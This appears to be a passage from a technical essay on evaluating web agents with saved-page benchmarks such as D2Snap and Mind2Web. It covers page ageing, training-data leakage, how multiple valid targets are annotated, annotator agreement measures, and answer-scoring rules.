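One remedy is to collect pages from failed agent runs and annotate those too. The annotations would need to allow more kinds of answers, because the right response to a dead end is often to press the browser's back button, which is not an element of the page, and sometimes to say that the task cannot continue. The pages also depend on which agent failed, so a builder should use several agents to avoid testing every model on one agent's mistakes.

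The choice of websites adds to the effect, because D2Snap inherits Online-Mind2Web's lack of sites with strong protection against bots.

### Ageing

A frozen page stays usable after the live site changes, but it becomes weaker evidence about the current web. A redesign may move the search box, replace a text link with an icon, or split one form across three pages.

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured how much a site's design matters. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different periods of web design. They kept the 231 goals and the underlying content the same, so only the interface and its code changed. The table gives the percentage of whole tasks that Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, completed on each version. The first versions have the oldest designs, the fifth is typical of today's sites, and the sixth is mostly a clean,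 minimal design.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Marked screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |

HTML always did better, but its lead shrank from 25 points on the first version to 3 on the fourth. A snapshot dataset with pages from only one period could therefore give a misleading estimate of how much the representation matters. The lead varied less for Gemma-3 12B, another open model, staying between 3 and 6 points on all six versions.

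Training a model on one design can make it perform worse on later ones. Ishmam and Marino trained the text model Qwen-3 4B on recordings from only the first version. It completed 23.0% of tasks on that version but only 9.7% on the fifth, where the untrained model had completed 18.8%. Training on versions one to five together raised its success rate on the unseen sixth version from 23.0% without training to 29.7%.

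These experiments used small models on three reconstructed sites, and stronger models may perform better on unfamiliar designs. The results are still a good reason to refresh a snapshot dataset regularly, especially if developers train models on older pages.

Software can check which pages have aged, so builders do not have to inspect every page by hand. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents, software replays the recorded actions on the live site and keeps the task if at least three attempts reach the recorded final page. If fewer succeed, a language model tries the task with the exact target spelled out, in case the site has changed but the task is still possible.

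The first stage is more informative than the second for snapshots, because a task may still be possible on a site whose pages no longer resemble the saved ones.

### Leakage into training data

A public dataset can also end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. The D2Snap repository contains both the saved pages and the evaluation code. If a developer trains a model on the annotated answers, it could return a memorised selector without identifying the page's purpose.

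Existing protections are weak. Deng and colleagues put Mind2Web's test data behind a password but printed the password in the paper. The password may stop automatic collection, but it won't stop a person. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains Online-Mind2Web, asks developers not to train agents on it, but this only works if they cooperate.

The D2Snap tasks may have leaked into training data before the pages did. Xue and colleagues took 167 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks directly from Mind2Web, which includes 1,009 tasks released for training. A model could therefore have learned from a recorded solution to a D2Snap task without anyone breaking the rules.

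Schiepanski and Piël's 2025 results come from a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024, before they built the D2Snap dataset, so memorised snapshots cannot explain those results. Newer models are more likely to have trained on the snapshots, which could distort a comparison between an old model and a new one.

Few studies directly measure leakage from web-agent datasets, but Mind2Web offers some evidence that familiarity with a website helps. Deng and colleagues trained the language model Flan-T5 XL on some tasks and tested it on others. It succeeded at 52.0% of steps when the training data included other tasks from the same websites, and at 38.9% when the websites were new. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, and learning a site's layout is not the same as memorising an answer. Still, the 13-point gap suggests that past exposure to a website can affect results as much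 as many of the differences researchers want to measure.

Studies of other image-based tests show the effect of leaked answers more directly. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), researchers deliberately trained image-reading models on test questions. The models' scores rose on the original questions and fell on altered versions, even when the training data contained only paraphrases of the test questions.

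Accidental leakage can have a smaller effect. *FineVision* (2025), an open training collection with many examples of computer interfaces, had a contamination rate of 1.02%. Removing the overlap with test sets lowered the trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks by 1.6 points. A small snapshot test is more vulnerable to leakage. If a test is scored out of 52, a model that has memorised the answers for five pages it would otherwise fail gains almost 10 percentage points.

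As with the altered questions, a tester could check a snapshot dataset for memorised answers by keeping a saved page and writing a new task that requires a different link. A model that has memorised the published answer would tend to return the old link. If the new task is equally hard, a model that reads the page should do about as well as before.

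## Marking every valid way forward

After saving the pages, the builder has to decide which elements on each page count as correct. There are often several, because websites repeat a link in the header and footer, place a search box beside a menu, and let shoppers apply filters in any order. Accepting only the element that the recorder used is easiest, but then the test, like Mind2Web, marks models wrong for choosing another valid one.

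### What a single answer does to the score

*GUI-Libra* (2026) describes a training method for agents that operate screens. The paper reduces the problem to one page with three possible actions: the recorded one, another that also works, and one that does not. A test that accepts only the recorded action measures how often the model chooses it, but not how often the model chooses each of the other two.

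Counting only the recorded action as correct can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a step has two valid actions, only one of which was recorded. One model chooses each of them half the time. Another chooses the recorded action 60% of the time and a wrong action 40% of the time. The second model scores 60% and the first only 50%, although the first never makes a mistake. Training against such a score also rewards a model for giving up valid alternatives, and *GUI-Libra* argues that this weakens the model's ability to recover from errors.

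*MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in mobile apps. It found 12,339 valid actions on 4,173 screenshots, or 2.95 per step on average. Accepting only the recorded action lowered agents' scores by up to 16.09 percentage points. The paper also estimates that single-answer datasets have up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action, assuming agents choose among the valid actions at random. The measured loss is smaller, probably because models and people often prefer the same obvious action.

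Web agent evaluations still commonly accept only one answer at each step. For example, *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a paper on how web agents choose elements, scores models on Mind2Web pages against the recorded step.

Even the recorded answer may be wrong. In *Guides That Cause Actions*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an offline test from successful WebArena runs, in which software had matched each recorded click to a numbered box. In one case the written instruction was to open the "Reports" menu, but the software had recorded "Pending Reviews" as the target. Three judge models reviewed 465 suspicious labels, moved 225 to a different element and found that another 128 had no matching box. The error rate across the whole dataset is lower, since these labels were reviewed because they looked wrong.

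The corrected test still accepts only one element per step. A trained Qwen model got 42.2% of the steps right, and 68.4% when it received the correct written instruction for each step. Gan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the poor quality of the model's own instructions. Some of the gap may also arise because the correct instruction reveals which of several valid routes the recorded run took.

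### Errors that were not mistakes

The clearest evidence about websites comes from *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*. Röder and colleagues ran SeeAct on Mind2Web with several models, then hand-sorted the errors from one run, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 168 recorded steps. The percentages below are consistent with a total of 79 errors.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
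|---|---|---|
| Reasonable alternative | 39.2% | Opening the Nike brand page instead of "Shoes" to buy Nike shoes |
| Different filter use or order | 11.4% | Choosing the size before the colour |
| Reasoning error | 21.5% | Selecting a clearly wrong item |
| Confusion between duplicate elements | 20.3% | Picking the wrong one of several similar buttons |
| Faulty task | 7.6% | The recorded action does not fit the task |

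The first two categories make up just over half of the errors, and in both the model did something sensible that the recorder had not done. The exact share is uncertain because the sample is small and deciding what counts as sensible takes judgement.

Some of the duplicate errors may also have been valid answers. Röder and colleagues describe a filter that has a checkbox with a link beside it. Clicking either has the same effect, but Mind2Web accepts only one. They also found cases where the model chose the element that contains the recorded one. The click would have worked in a browser, but Mind2Web counts it as wrong.

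To add valid alternatives without annotating every page again, the method searches each recording for actions that could be done in a different order. Suppose a worker looking for black shoes in size 10 filtered by colour and then by size. The size filter was already on the page when the worker chose the colour, so the method also counts it as a valid action at that earlier step. It identifies the element by a short CSS selector and accepts the swap only if the order doesn't affect the result. That condition matters because an "Add to cart" button may also appear on the earlier page, before the shopper has chosen a size.

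The added answers raised scores by up to 8.3%. But the method finds only elements that the worker used in the same task. It can accept two filters in either order, but it cannot add the search bar or the Nike brand page as valid routes if the worker never used them. It therefore cannot fix most of the errors in the largest category.

### Finding routes that nobody recorded

One remedy is to record more people doing each task. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, collects several successful recordings of each task and joins them wherever they reach the same screen. An agent can switch between recorded routes at these shared screens and succeeds if it reaches the end. However, a route that nobody recorded still counts as a failure.

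Annotators can instead list the valid actions at each step, including ones that nobody demonstrated. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for 100 desktop tasks, after removing redundant actions from the recordings. The lists are only as complete as the annotators' knowledge. For example, a browser can reopen a closed tab through its history menu or with a keyboard shortcut, but an annotator who doesn't know the shortcut won't list it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not know the most efficient methods.

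In pilot studies, Im and colleagues found that people were better at extending and correcting a list than at writing one from scratch. They therefore had two language models propose actions for each screen. Annotators removed the bad proposals and added missing ones, and three people then checked each step and decided by majority vote. This should catch more of the unusual routes, but it could favour models similar to those that wrote the proposals if annotators accept doubtful ones too easily.

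Listing the valid actions at each step takes much less work than recording every complete route, but the agent cannot follow the alternatives. When an agent chooses a valid alternative in MobiBench, the next screen still comes from the original recording, and the test rewrites the agent's history to show the recorded action instead.

### Valid target sets

Each page in the D2Snap dataset is a separate question, so there is no history to rewrite. Two software engineers who did not write the paper independently marked every valid target set on each page. A valid target set is a minimal group of elements that need input for the task to move from one page state to the next.

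A set is "minimal" if leaving out any element would keep the task from advancing. On the three-line drug checker, `#drug` and `#add` form one set, because the user has to type a name in the box and then click the button to add a drug. If the page also had a link to a list of common drugs, that link could be a second set by itself. A correct answer has to include every element of at least one set.

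Schiepanski and Piël accept any target marked by either engineer, so the footer link counts even if one of them overlooks it. This rule also accepts targets that one engineer marked by mistake. MobiBench's majority vote would remove more of these mistakes, but it can also discard a valid route that only one annotator noticed.

### The gov.uk page

The paper prints the annotations for one page of the British government's website, gov.uk. They contain five valid target sets:

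| Route | Elements | CSS selector | Box number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in the main list | One link | Yes | 22 |
| Link in the footer | One link | Yes | 60 |
| Search in the page | Text box and button | Yes | 4 and 5 |
| Link in the header menu | One link | Yes | None |
| Search in the header | Link and button | Yes | None |

Each of the three single links is the fifteenth item in its list, which suggests they lead to the same page. Each of these sets has one element because a link opens the next page by itself, while the search set has two because a search needs both a query and a way to submit it.

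A user could also submit the query with the Enter key, in which case the text box alone would be enough. The D2Snap prompt excludes this by allowing only pointing and clicking. The size of a minimal set therefore depends on both the page and the actions the tester allows.

The header search set looks incomplete because it contains a link and a button but no text box for the query. A model could pass by naming those two elements, but an agent that used only those two would submit an empty search. Builders can catch such errors by trying each set on the live page before they save it.

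### Answers that exist only in the HTML

Schiepanski and Piël don't explain why neither header route has a box position or a number, but the elements were probably in closed menus. The selector for the header link places it in a dropdown list in the site's "super navigation header". The government's guide to this component, *Layout super navigation header*, requires its menus to close when users press the Escape key. *Launching GOV.UK's new menu bar* (2021), a blog post by the team that built the menu bar, shows a header with a menu button and a magnifying-glass icon for search. The topic links and the search form were probably in the page's HTML but not on the screen.

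This fits the header's search link less well, because the magnifying-glass icon is visible while the menus are closed. The selector may refer to a separate, hidden link.

A model reading the HTML therefore has five accepted answers on this page, while a model reading either kind of screenshot has three. The two extra answers affect the score only if the model chooses one of them instead of a visible route. Under the prompt, the model must give a single route and prefer the most "expressive" of several equivalent elements, so it may well choose the link in the main list.

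The scoring is hard to defend when a model chooses the hidden link, because none of the five sets includes the menu button. A model that looks at the screenshot and proposes opening the menu fails, while one that reads the HTML and names the link behind the button passes.

Shortening the HTML can make the problem worse. Schiepanski and Piël's method scores each HTML attribute from 0 to 1 and drops those below a chosen threshold. The main version in their results uses a threshold of 0.3, so it drops the `hidden` attribute, which scores 0.28 and tells the browser not to display an element. It keeps accessibility attributes, which score 0.62 and can also indicate that a menu is closed.

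The code that draws the boxes can also change which answers are available. When Röder and colleagues drew boxes from the coordinates stored in Mind2Web, some boxes were for items in closed dropdown menus. A screenshot marked this way could also include these hidden items as answers, but their boxes would surround nothing visible and might cover other parts of the page.

Testers can check how much the imbalance matters by scoring the same answers twice, once with every valid set and once with only the sets that exist in all representations. On the gov.uk page, the second score would use the three visible routes. If HTML's advantage disappears, hidden elements probably caused it. The same check works for targets inside embedded documents that appear only in screenshots.

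A more complete solution is to annotate the closed menu as an agent would use it. The HTML answer would include both the menu button and the link, while the image answer would include only the menu button because the link is not yet visible in the screenshot.

### How far "advances the task" should stretch

Schiepanski and Piël define progress as a transition between adjacent page states. Read strictly, this definition covers only routes to the next page in the recording. The gov.uk annotations are broader because they accept both a search, which opens a results page, and the links, which presumably open a topic page. Only one of these can be the next recorded page, so the engineers accepted at least one route that leaves the recording.

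The definition of progress determines which sets of elements are valid. A shop page might have colour and size filters and an "Apply" button. If progress means reaching the recorded page of black shoes in size 10, the only valid set contains all three elements. If any step towards the goal counts, the colour filter with "Apply" is one valid set and the size filter with "Apply" is another. A model that names only the colour filter and the button passes under the broad definition but fails under the strict one.

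On shops that update the results after every click, each filter is a complete set by itself. A saved page may not show whether a shop works this way, so annotators need to see the live site or a recording of how the page responds.

A builder could require every accepted action to reduce the number of steps left. This rule excludes aimless clicks, but also harmless detours. On the gov.uk page, opening the header menu leads to a link that is already visible further down. This brings the agent no closer to the goal, so the rule would reject it just as it would a click that does nothing. Accepting all detours creates another problem, because many websites have a search box on nearly every page. If annotators always accept the search box, a model could pass many pages by naming it and its button each time, especially since D2Snap does not check what the model would type. Testers can measure this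 weakness by scoring a simple program that always gives that answer.

**Optional steps.** Sorting results by price may help a user find the cheapest product, but the sort control does not belong in a minimal set if the user can also find the product by reading the list. Whether a form field is optional depends on what it already contains. For example, the date field on a truck rental form is optional only if it already shows the correct date.

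The D2Snap scoring rule allows a limited number of extra elements, such as an information box, on the assumption that they are harmless. They often are, but Wang and colleagues found that one stray click on a settings page could turn a correct solution into a failure. They saw the same result when an agent did not click "Save", which a minimal set should include.

**Cookie banners.** The definition of a valid target set does not mention cookie banners, but it clearly covers two cases. If a banner blocks the page, the user has to close it first, so "Accept" and "Reject" are each a valid set. If the banner sits at the bottom and blocks nothing, closing it is optional, so its buttons belong in no set.

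Between these cases, a banner may cover only the link that the task needs. The link isn't visible in the screenshot, so the right answer there is to close the banner, but a model given the HTML may name the link without detecting that it is covered. Clicking the link would work if the scaffold activates the element directly, but a scaffold that clicks at a position on the screen would hit the banner.

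Builders should settle such cases in written instructions before annotation starts, or each annotator will apply a different definition. Builders can also label each set as direct, a detour or dependent on a hidden element. A tester could then calculate strict and lenient scores from the same answers and see whether the models' ranking depends on the definition.

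## Measuring agreement between annotators

Two people who annotate the same page rarely mark exactly the same elements, so the answers a snapshot test accepts depend partly on who annotated the page. Schiepanski and Piël report an agreement of 0.89 between the two engineers who annotated the D2Snap dataset.

That number comes from three counts. Annotator A marked 471 targets, annotator B marked 499, and 432 of A's marks match one of B's. This leaves 39 marks that only A made and 67 that only B made.

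If A's marks serve as the reference, B found 432 of the 471 (a recall of 0.92), and 432 of B's 499 marks were correct (a precision of 0.87). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

*F1 = 2 × 432 / (471 + 499) = 0.89*

Using annotator B as the reference instead of annotator A swaps precision and recall but gives the same F1, so the tester doesn't have to decide which annotator was right. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, describes F1 as a common way to measure agreement when annotators mark pieces of a text.

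Dividing the matches by all the distinct marks instead gives 432 / 538 = 0.80. This figure is lower because each match counts once rather than twice. It adds no information, but it is easier to interpret here because D2Snap accepts marks from either engineer. About one in five of its accepted marks (106 of 538) comes from only one of them.

### When two marks match

Two marks can match only if they belong to the same snapshot and the same representation. The rest of the rule depends on the representation:

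- **Marked screenshot:** the box numbers must be equal.
- **HTML:** the CSS selectors must pick the same element, even if the annotators wrote them differently. On the three-line drug checker, `#add` and `button` match because the page has only one button.
- **Plain screenshot:** the two rectangles must have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.75.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. On the British government's website, the correct link in the main list is 108 pixels high. If a second annotator draws the same box 3 pixels lower, the boxes share 105 of the 111 pixel rows they cover, so their IoU is 0.95. The link in the footer is only 18 pixels high, so the same shift leaves 15 shared rows out of 21 and an IoU of 0.71, which is too low for the marks to count as a match.

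Two annotators can mark the same small target quite differently. For *FineState-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can set on-screen controls, two annotators labelled 200 examples. The median intersection over union (IoU) between their labels was 0.835 for the whole control but 0.68 for the part of it that changes the setting. If agreement required an IoU of at least 0.75, at least half of the label pairs for that smaller part would count as disagreements.

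Such mismatches often occur even when both boxes indicate the same thing to click. *MAGNET* (2026) compared boxes from a language model with boxes from an automatic screen parser, and the IoU reached 0.7 in only 42.3% of 787 cases. Manual inspection showed that the main cause was the choice between a clickable container and the icon inside it. This problem would be smaller if D2Snap's boxes came from the page's layout instead of being drawn by hand, because two people who chose the same element would get the same box.

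An average IoU also measures how closely boxes coincide, whereas D2Snap's F1 of 0.89 measures how many targets two people had in common. Three annotators' boxes in *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of medical software, had a mean IoU of 0.874, which is close to D2Snap's figure but describes a different kind of agreement.

### Cohen's kappa and the missing count

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

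*κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)*

*Pₒ* is the share of items on which the annotators agree. *Pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement makes sense when annotators choose from fixed options. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), five annotators looked at 196 screenshots and decided which of two boxes an instruction referred to. Two people who guessed would agree half the time, so raw agreement would be misleading. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two annotators, and obtained 0.787.

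When annotators mark targets on a web page, calculating kappa requires the number of elements that both left unmarked, which depends on what counts as a candidate. A marked screenshot may have a few dozen numbered boxes, while the HTML of an average Mind2Web page has more than 1,000 elements. On a plain screenshot, an annotator could draw a rectangle almost anywhere, so there is no natural count.

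The table shows kappa for the same D2Snap marks, calculated with three invented pools of candidates for the whole dataset.

| Candidates | Per page | Unmarked by both | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 15 | 222 | 0.861 | 0.537 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 96 | 4,462 | 0.979 | 0.825 | 0.88 |
| 50,000 | 962 | 49,462 | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the annotators mark more than 60% of the candidates, so they would often agree by chance. In the last row, each marks about 1%, so nearly all their agreement is on elements that nobody would have chosen, such as layout containers and unrelated links.

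Kappa ends up at the same value as F1 for a mathematical reason. If *a* is the number of elements that both marked, *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them marked, and *d* is the number that neither marked, then:

*κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]*

As *d* grows, the terms without it become negligible. It then cancels out, leaving 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is F1.

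Hripcsak (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, notes that the number of negative cases is also undefined for internet searches and for phrases marked in a text, and suggests F1 as a suitable measure of a reference standard's reliability in such studies. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, gives an example in which two raters both pick 227 items and disagree on 81. Kappa is 0.675 when both reject 192 items, and it approaches the F1 of 0.849 as that number rises to nearly 40,000.

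The 2025 version of the D2Snap paper reported a kappa of about 0.7, and the 2026 revision reports the F1 of 0.89. The higher figure is not evidence that the annotations improved, because the marks behind it would also give a kappa of 0.70 with about 15 candidates per page, as the first row of the table shows. The annotations may also have changed between the versions, but the two figures are not enough to tell.

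Verbal labels make the mistake easier to make. On a common scale for kappa, 0.7 is "substantial" agreement and 0.89 is "almost perfect". James points out that not all researchers accept the thresholds of such scales, and that F1 has no standard scale.

### What an F1 of 0.89 leaves open

The published F1 compares single elements, while D2Snap scores a model's answer against whole sets, so the F1 can miss differences in how annotators group elements. On the shop page with two filters and an "Apply" button, one annotator might put all three elements into one set, while the other makes two sets, each with one filter and the button. If each element counts once, their F1 is 1.0, although the two annotations accept different answers.

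A stricter measure would count a match only when two sets are identical. The British government page has five sets with seven elements in total. If a second annotator marked everything except the button of the search box in the page, F1 would be 2 × 6 / (7 + 6) = 0.92 for elements but 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.80 for sets. The set score is more relevant to the test because the missing button changes which answers pass.

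Agreement is calculated only from marks that at least one engineer made, so it doesn't account for routes that both missed. If the engineers missed routes independently of each other, the three counts give an estimate of about 6 marks that both missed (39 × 67 / 432). Biologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The true number is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same things. An obscure menu is hard for both engineers to find, and they may share habits that other users lack. James warns that annotators with similar backgrounds can agree closely while amplifying a shared bias. The two engineers can also make the same mistake. For example, if both marked the government site's header search without its text box, that error raised their F1.

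Quality checks don't reliably catch ambiguous instructions. *VenusBench-GD* (2025), a benchmark for finding elements on screens, reports that annotators had checked earlier benchmarks, but some instructions still fit several elements when only one is marked as correct.

An overall F1 can hide a few pages with very poor agreement. In *TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026), three people re-annotated 15 screenshots by drawing a box around every button, text field and other control. Their mean F1 against the original annotations was 0.933. The same mean could come from 14 screenshots with perfect agreement and one with none. The annotators' job was also easier in one respect, because they didn't have to decide whether a control would advance a task.

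Pages with more marks also count for more in the D2Snap figure. Marks match only within one representation (selector, box position or number), so an element that exists in all three may count three times. On the government page, all seven elements have a selector but only four also have a box position and a number, which makes 15 marks. A page with one visible button would have three. The government page would then affect F1 five times as much, although both pages count equally in an average of model scores over pages.

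Repeated counting also makes the sample look larger than it is. If an engineer overlooks the footer link, that creates three disagreements, while overlooking the hidden header link creates only one. Even if the engineers agree on an element, their boxes may overlap too little, which adds a disagreement unrelated to the task.

A separate F1 for each representation would remove the repeated counting, and a list of F1 scores by page would show which pages have problems. James also recommends confidence intervals. For a snapshot dataset, the tester should calculate one by repeatedly drawing 52 pages at random, with replacement, and recalculating F1 each time. Drawing individual marks instead would treat three records of the same link as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

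### Combining the annotations

After measuring the disagreement, the builder has to decide which marks the test will accept. The usual options are to accept every mark made by either annotator (the union), accept only those made by both (the intersection), or have someone review the disagreements (adjudication).

| Method | Accepted D2Snap marks | Effect on model scores | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
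| Union | 538 | Highest | Accepting a wrong answer |
| Intersection | 432 | Lowest | Rejecting a valid route |
| Adjudication | 432 to 538 | In between | Relying on the reviewer's judgement |

The range for adjudication assumes that the reviewer only chooses among the disputed marks. A reviewer who also adds a route that both annotators missed could raise scores above those from the union. With only two annotators, a majority vote requires both to agree, so it isn't a fourth option.

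These directions hold when the builder combines whole sets, but combining the elements within them can have the opposite effect. Suppose A's set for a search is the text box and the button, while B's is the text box alone. If the builder accepts either set, the test becomes easier because a model can pass by naming only the text box. If the builder merges them into one set, every model has to name both elements. Similarly, the intersection of whole sets is empty because the two sets differ, but the intersection of their elements contains the text box. A builder should therefore state whether the union or intersection applies to sets or to elements.

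The choice of method usually changes scores by less than the number of disputed marks suggests, because a model that picks the obvious link passes under all three methods. The choice affects only answers that depend on a disputed mark, but in a test of 52 pages, three such answers would move a score by nearly six percentage points.

Search-engine research offers some evidence on whether disagreement between annotators changes the ranking of systems. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, describe a test on 48 search topics for which three people independently judged the documents. Scores differed between the union and the intersection of their judgments, but the systems stayed in nearly the same order. NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* describes a larger check that ranks systems under a sample of 100,003 combinations of individual judges, as well as under adjudicated and majority judgments.

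This result may not carry over to snapshot tests. In search, each topic has many documents, so one disputed judgment has little effect, but on a snapshot page it can decide between a pass and a fail. Disputed marks may also favour one representation. If only one of two engineers marked links in closed menus, accepting every link that either marked would raise scores for HTML but not for screenshots. Even for search engines, *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) questions whether the old finding applies to newer test collections, which have shorter documents and less precise descriptions of what the user wants.

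Adjudication is practical for a dataset as small as D2Snap. The 106 disputed marks may represent as few as 36 distinct elements, since one element can account for three marks. A reviewer could try each element on the live site soon after the capture, which would settle many cases better than a vote. If the site has already changed, the tester can score every model against both the union and the intersection of the two annotators' marks. If a model leads under only one of these, its lead depends on marks the annotators disagreed on.

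## Scoring a model's answer

Once the builder has defined the valid target sets, a short program can score each answer. The D2Snap program passes an answer if it contains every element of at least one valid set and is not too long.

Let *A* be the set of elements that the model names, and let *S₁*, …, *Sₙ* be the valid target sets for that page in the representation the model received. The answer passes if

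*Sᵢ ⊆ A* for at least one *i*, and |*A*| ≤ 3 × max(|*S₁*|, …, |*Sₙ*|)

The vertical bars mean the number of elements in a set. This is a superset rule because an answer may contain other elements in addition to a whole valid set.

On the marked screenshot of the British government's page, the valid sets are {22}, {60} and {4, 5}. The largest set has two elements, so an answer may have up to six. The table applies the rule to four invented answers.

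| Answer | Complete valid sets | Elements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | {22} | 1 | Pass |
| 4 | None, because the search button (5) is missing | 1 | Fail |
| 4, 5, 22, 60 | All three | 4 | Pass |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 22, 60 | All three | 7 | Fail, too long |

The answer with four elements passes by listing every visible route, but an agent could not carry it out as written. Clicking link 22 would change the page, so the remaining numbers would refer to different elements or to none.

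The cap depends on the largest valid set, even when the model takes a shorter route. On this page, a model could name link 22 and five unrelated elements and still pass, because the search route has two elements. If the page had no search box, the cap would be three and the same answer would fail. Adding a longer route to the annotations makes the test more lenient even for models that don't take that route.

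### Extra and harmful clicks

The main objection to the superset rule is that extra clicks can be harmful. Suppose the task is to buy the items in a shopping basket, and the only valid set contains just the "Checkout" button. A model that names both "Checkout" and "Remove item" passes, although an agent that clicked both might not buy every item.

Schiepanski and Piël prompt the model to suggest only mandatory elements, and they report that answers reached the size cap at most twice per representation. Models therefore did not pass mainly by producing very long lists. But the two-element basket answer is below the cap on any page, so this count does not show how often a passing answer included a wrong click. Testers can find out by also reporting the share of answers that exactly match a valid set.

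A stricter rule could limit the share of irrelevant elements. *PointerBench* (2026), a test of precise pointing on screens, sets a similar limit for rectangles. A predicted rectangle must cover at least 90% of the annotated one, and at least 70% of the predicted rectangle must lie inside the annotated one. If a snapshot test required at least 70% of the named elements to belong to a single valid set, one extra element would break the rule for a set of one or two elements but not for a set of three.

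That would also fail answers that include harmless extras, such as an information box. A more direct solution is to mark the elements on each page that an agent must not click, and fail any answer that includes one. Mind2Web similarly uses fake clicks to mark steps with real consequences, and Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the user for confirmation when it predicts one. For a snapshot dataset, annotators would also have to mark harmful elements that are not part of the task.

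### Tolerance for near misses

The program also checks whether an element the model named is the one the annotators marked. For marked screenshots, the numbers must match. For plain screenshots, Schiepanski and Piël enlarge each annotated box by 10 pixels and accept any point inside it. For HTML, they also accept a match through the parent node, the element directly above in the page's tree. These tolerances are separate from the rules for comparing two annotators.

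A ten-pixel margin matters more for small targets. If it applies on every side, the area accepted for the link in the main list grows by 22%, while the area for the thin footer link more than doubles. The margin can also make neighbouring targets overlap. On the government page, the search box ends where its button begins, so their enlarged boxes share a strip about 21 pixels wide. A single click there could count as a click on both elements, unless the program allows each click to match only one.

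In HTML, accepting an element inside the marked one is safer than accepting an element that contains it. If the annotators marked a link and the model selects the text inside it, clicking the text normally works, because browsers pass a click up the tree to the surrounding elements. If the model instead selects the list item around the link, a click may land on empty space beside the link.

Mind2Web can accept elements other than the recorded one as correct. Its program starts at the recorded element and, if that isn't clickable, moves up the page's element tree to the nearest element that is. It then accepts the clickable element and everything visible inside its rectangle on the page. Deng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the program had moved up the tree and found that the method worked.

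The 2025 version of the D2Snap test was looser and accepted a parent, child or sibling of the correct node. Siblings are elements with the same parent. On the three-line drug checker, the heading, the text box and the "Add" button are all siblings, so a model that named only the heading could get credit when the correct answer was the text box or the button. The test made no similar allowance for marked screenshots, so the looser rule could only help HTML in a comparison between the two.

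### Typed text, operations and order

The D2Snap prompt includes a worked example in which the task is to add 2 and 3 on a calculator page. The correct answer names the text field and the "Solve" button. The model describes each element and gives its location, but the reply has no place for the text to type, so the scoring program doesn't score that text. It also doesn't check the order of the elements or whether the model intended to type in the field or only click it.

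Mind2Web scores more of each action, using four measures:

- **Element accuracy** is the share of steps at which the model chose an acceptable element.
- **Operation F1** compares the predicted operation and any typed or selected value with the recorded ones, word by word.
- **Step success rate** is the share of steps at which both the element and the operation are correct.
- **Whole-task success rate** is the share of tasks in which every step succeeded.

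On the drug checker, suppose the recorded action is to type "Novolin N" and the model types "Novolin R" in the right box. If "type" counts as one word, two of the three words match and operation F1 is 0.67. The step still fails because the operation is not entirely correct.

Operation F1 gives partial credit for text that is nearly right, which is reasonable for a search query but not for the name of a medicine. Its scores also differed little among the models that Deng and colleagues trained. The table shows their results, in percent, for new tasks on familiar websites. They tested GPT-4 on only 50 tasks and did not train it on the dataset.

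| Model | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base | 43.6 | 76.8 | 41.0 | 4.0 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 53.4 | 75.7 | 50.3 | 7.1 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 55.1 | 75.7 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 41.6 | 60.6 | 36.2 | 2.0 |

Element accuracy rises by 11.5 points from the smallest Flan-T5 model to the largest, while operation F1 falls slightly. Nearly all the improvement in step success therefore comes from choosing the correct element more often.

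### Clicks inside a box or near a point

Tests that use screenshots usually count a click as correct if it lands inside the target's rectangle. This is simple, but a near miss scores the same as a click on the other side of the page. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) also reports a distance error, which is the shortest distance from the click to the rectangle, or zero if the click is inside. Many small errors may mean the model has a problem with coordinates, while large errors suggest that it chose another element.

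Some tests let a model propose several points. *MedSPOT* accepts a step if any of them lies inside the target. Much like the superset rule, this is lenient, because an agent has to click one of the points first.

Mobile tests often use a distance threshold instead. *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant* (2024) describes the rule for Android in the Wild, a large dataset of recorded phone tasks. Two taps match if they are within 14% of the screen distance of each other, or if both fall inside the same detected box after it is enlarged to 240% of its original size.

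A threshold like this is convenient when a recording contains only the point that a person touched, because the tester doesn't need to know the boundaries of the button. But 14% of the width of a 1,080-pixel phone screen is 151 pixels in every direction. On a web page 1,280 pixels wide, it is 179 pixels, about ten times the height of the government page's footer link, so a click on any of several neighbouring links would count as correct.

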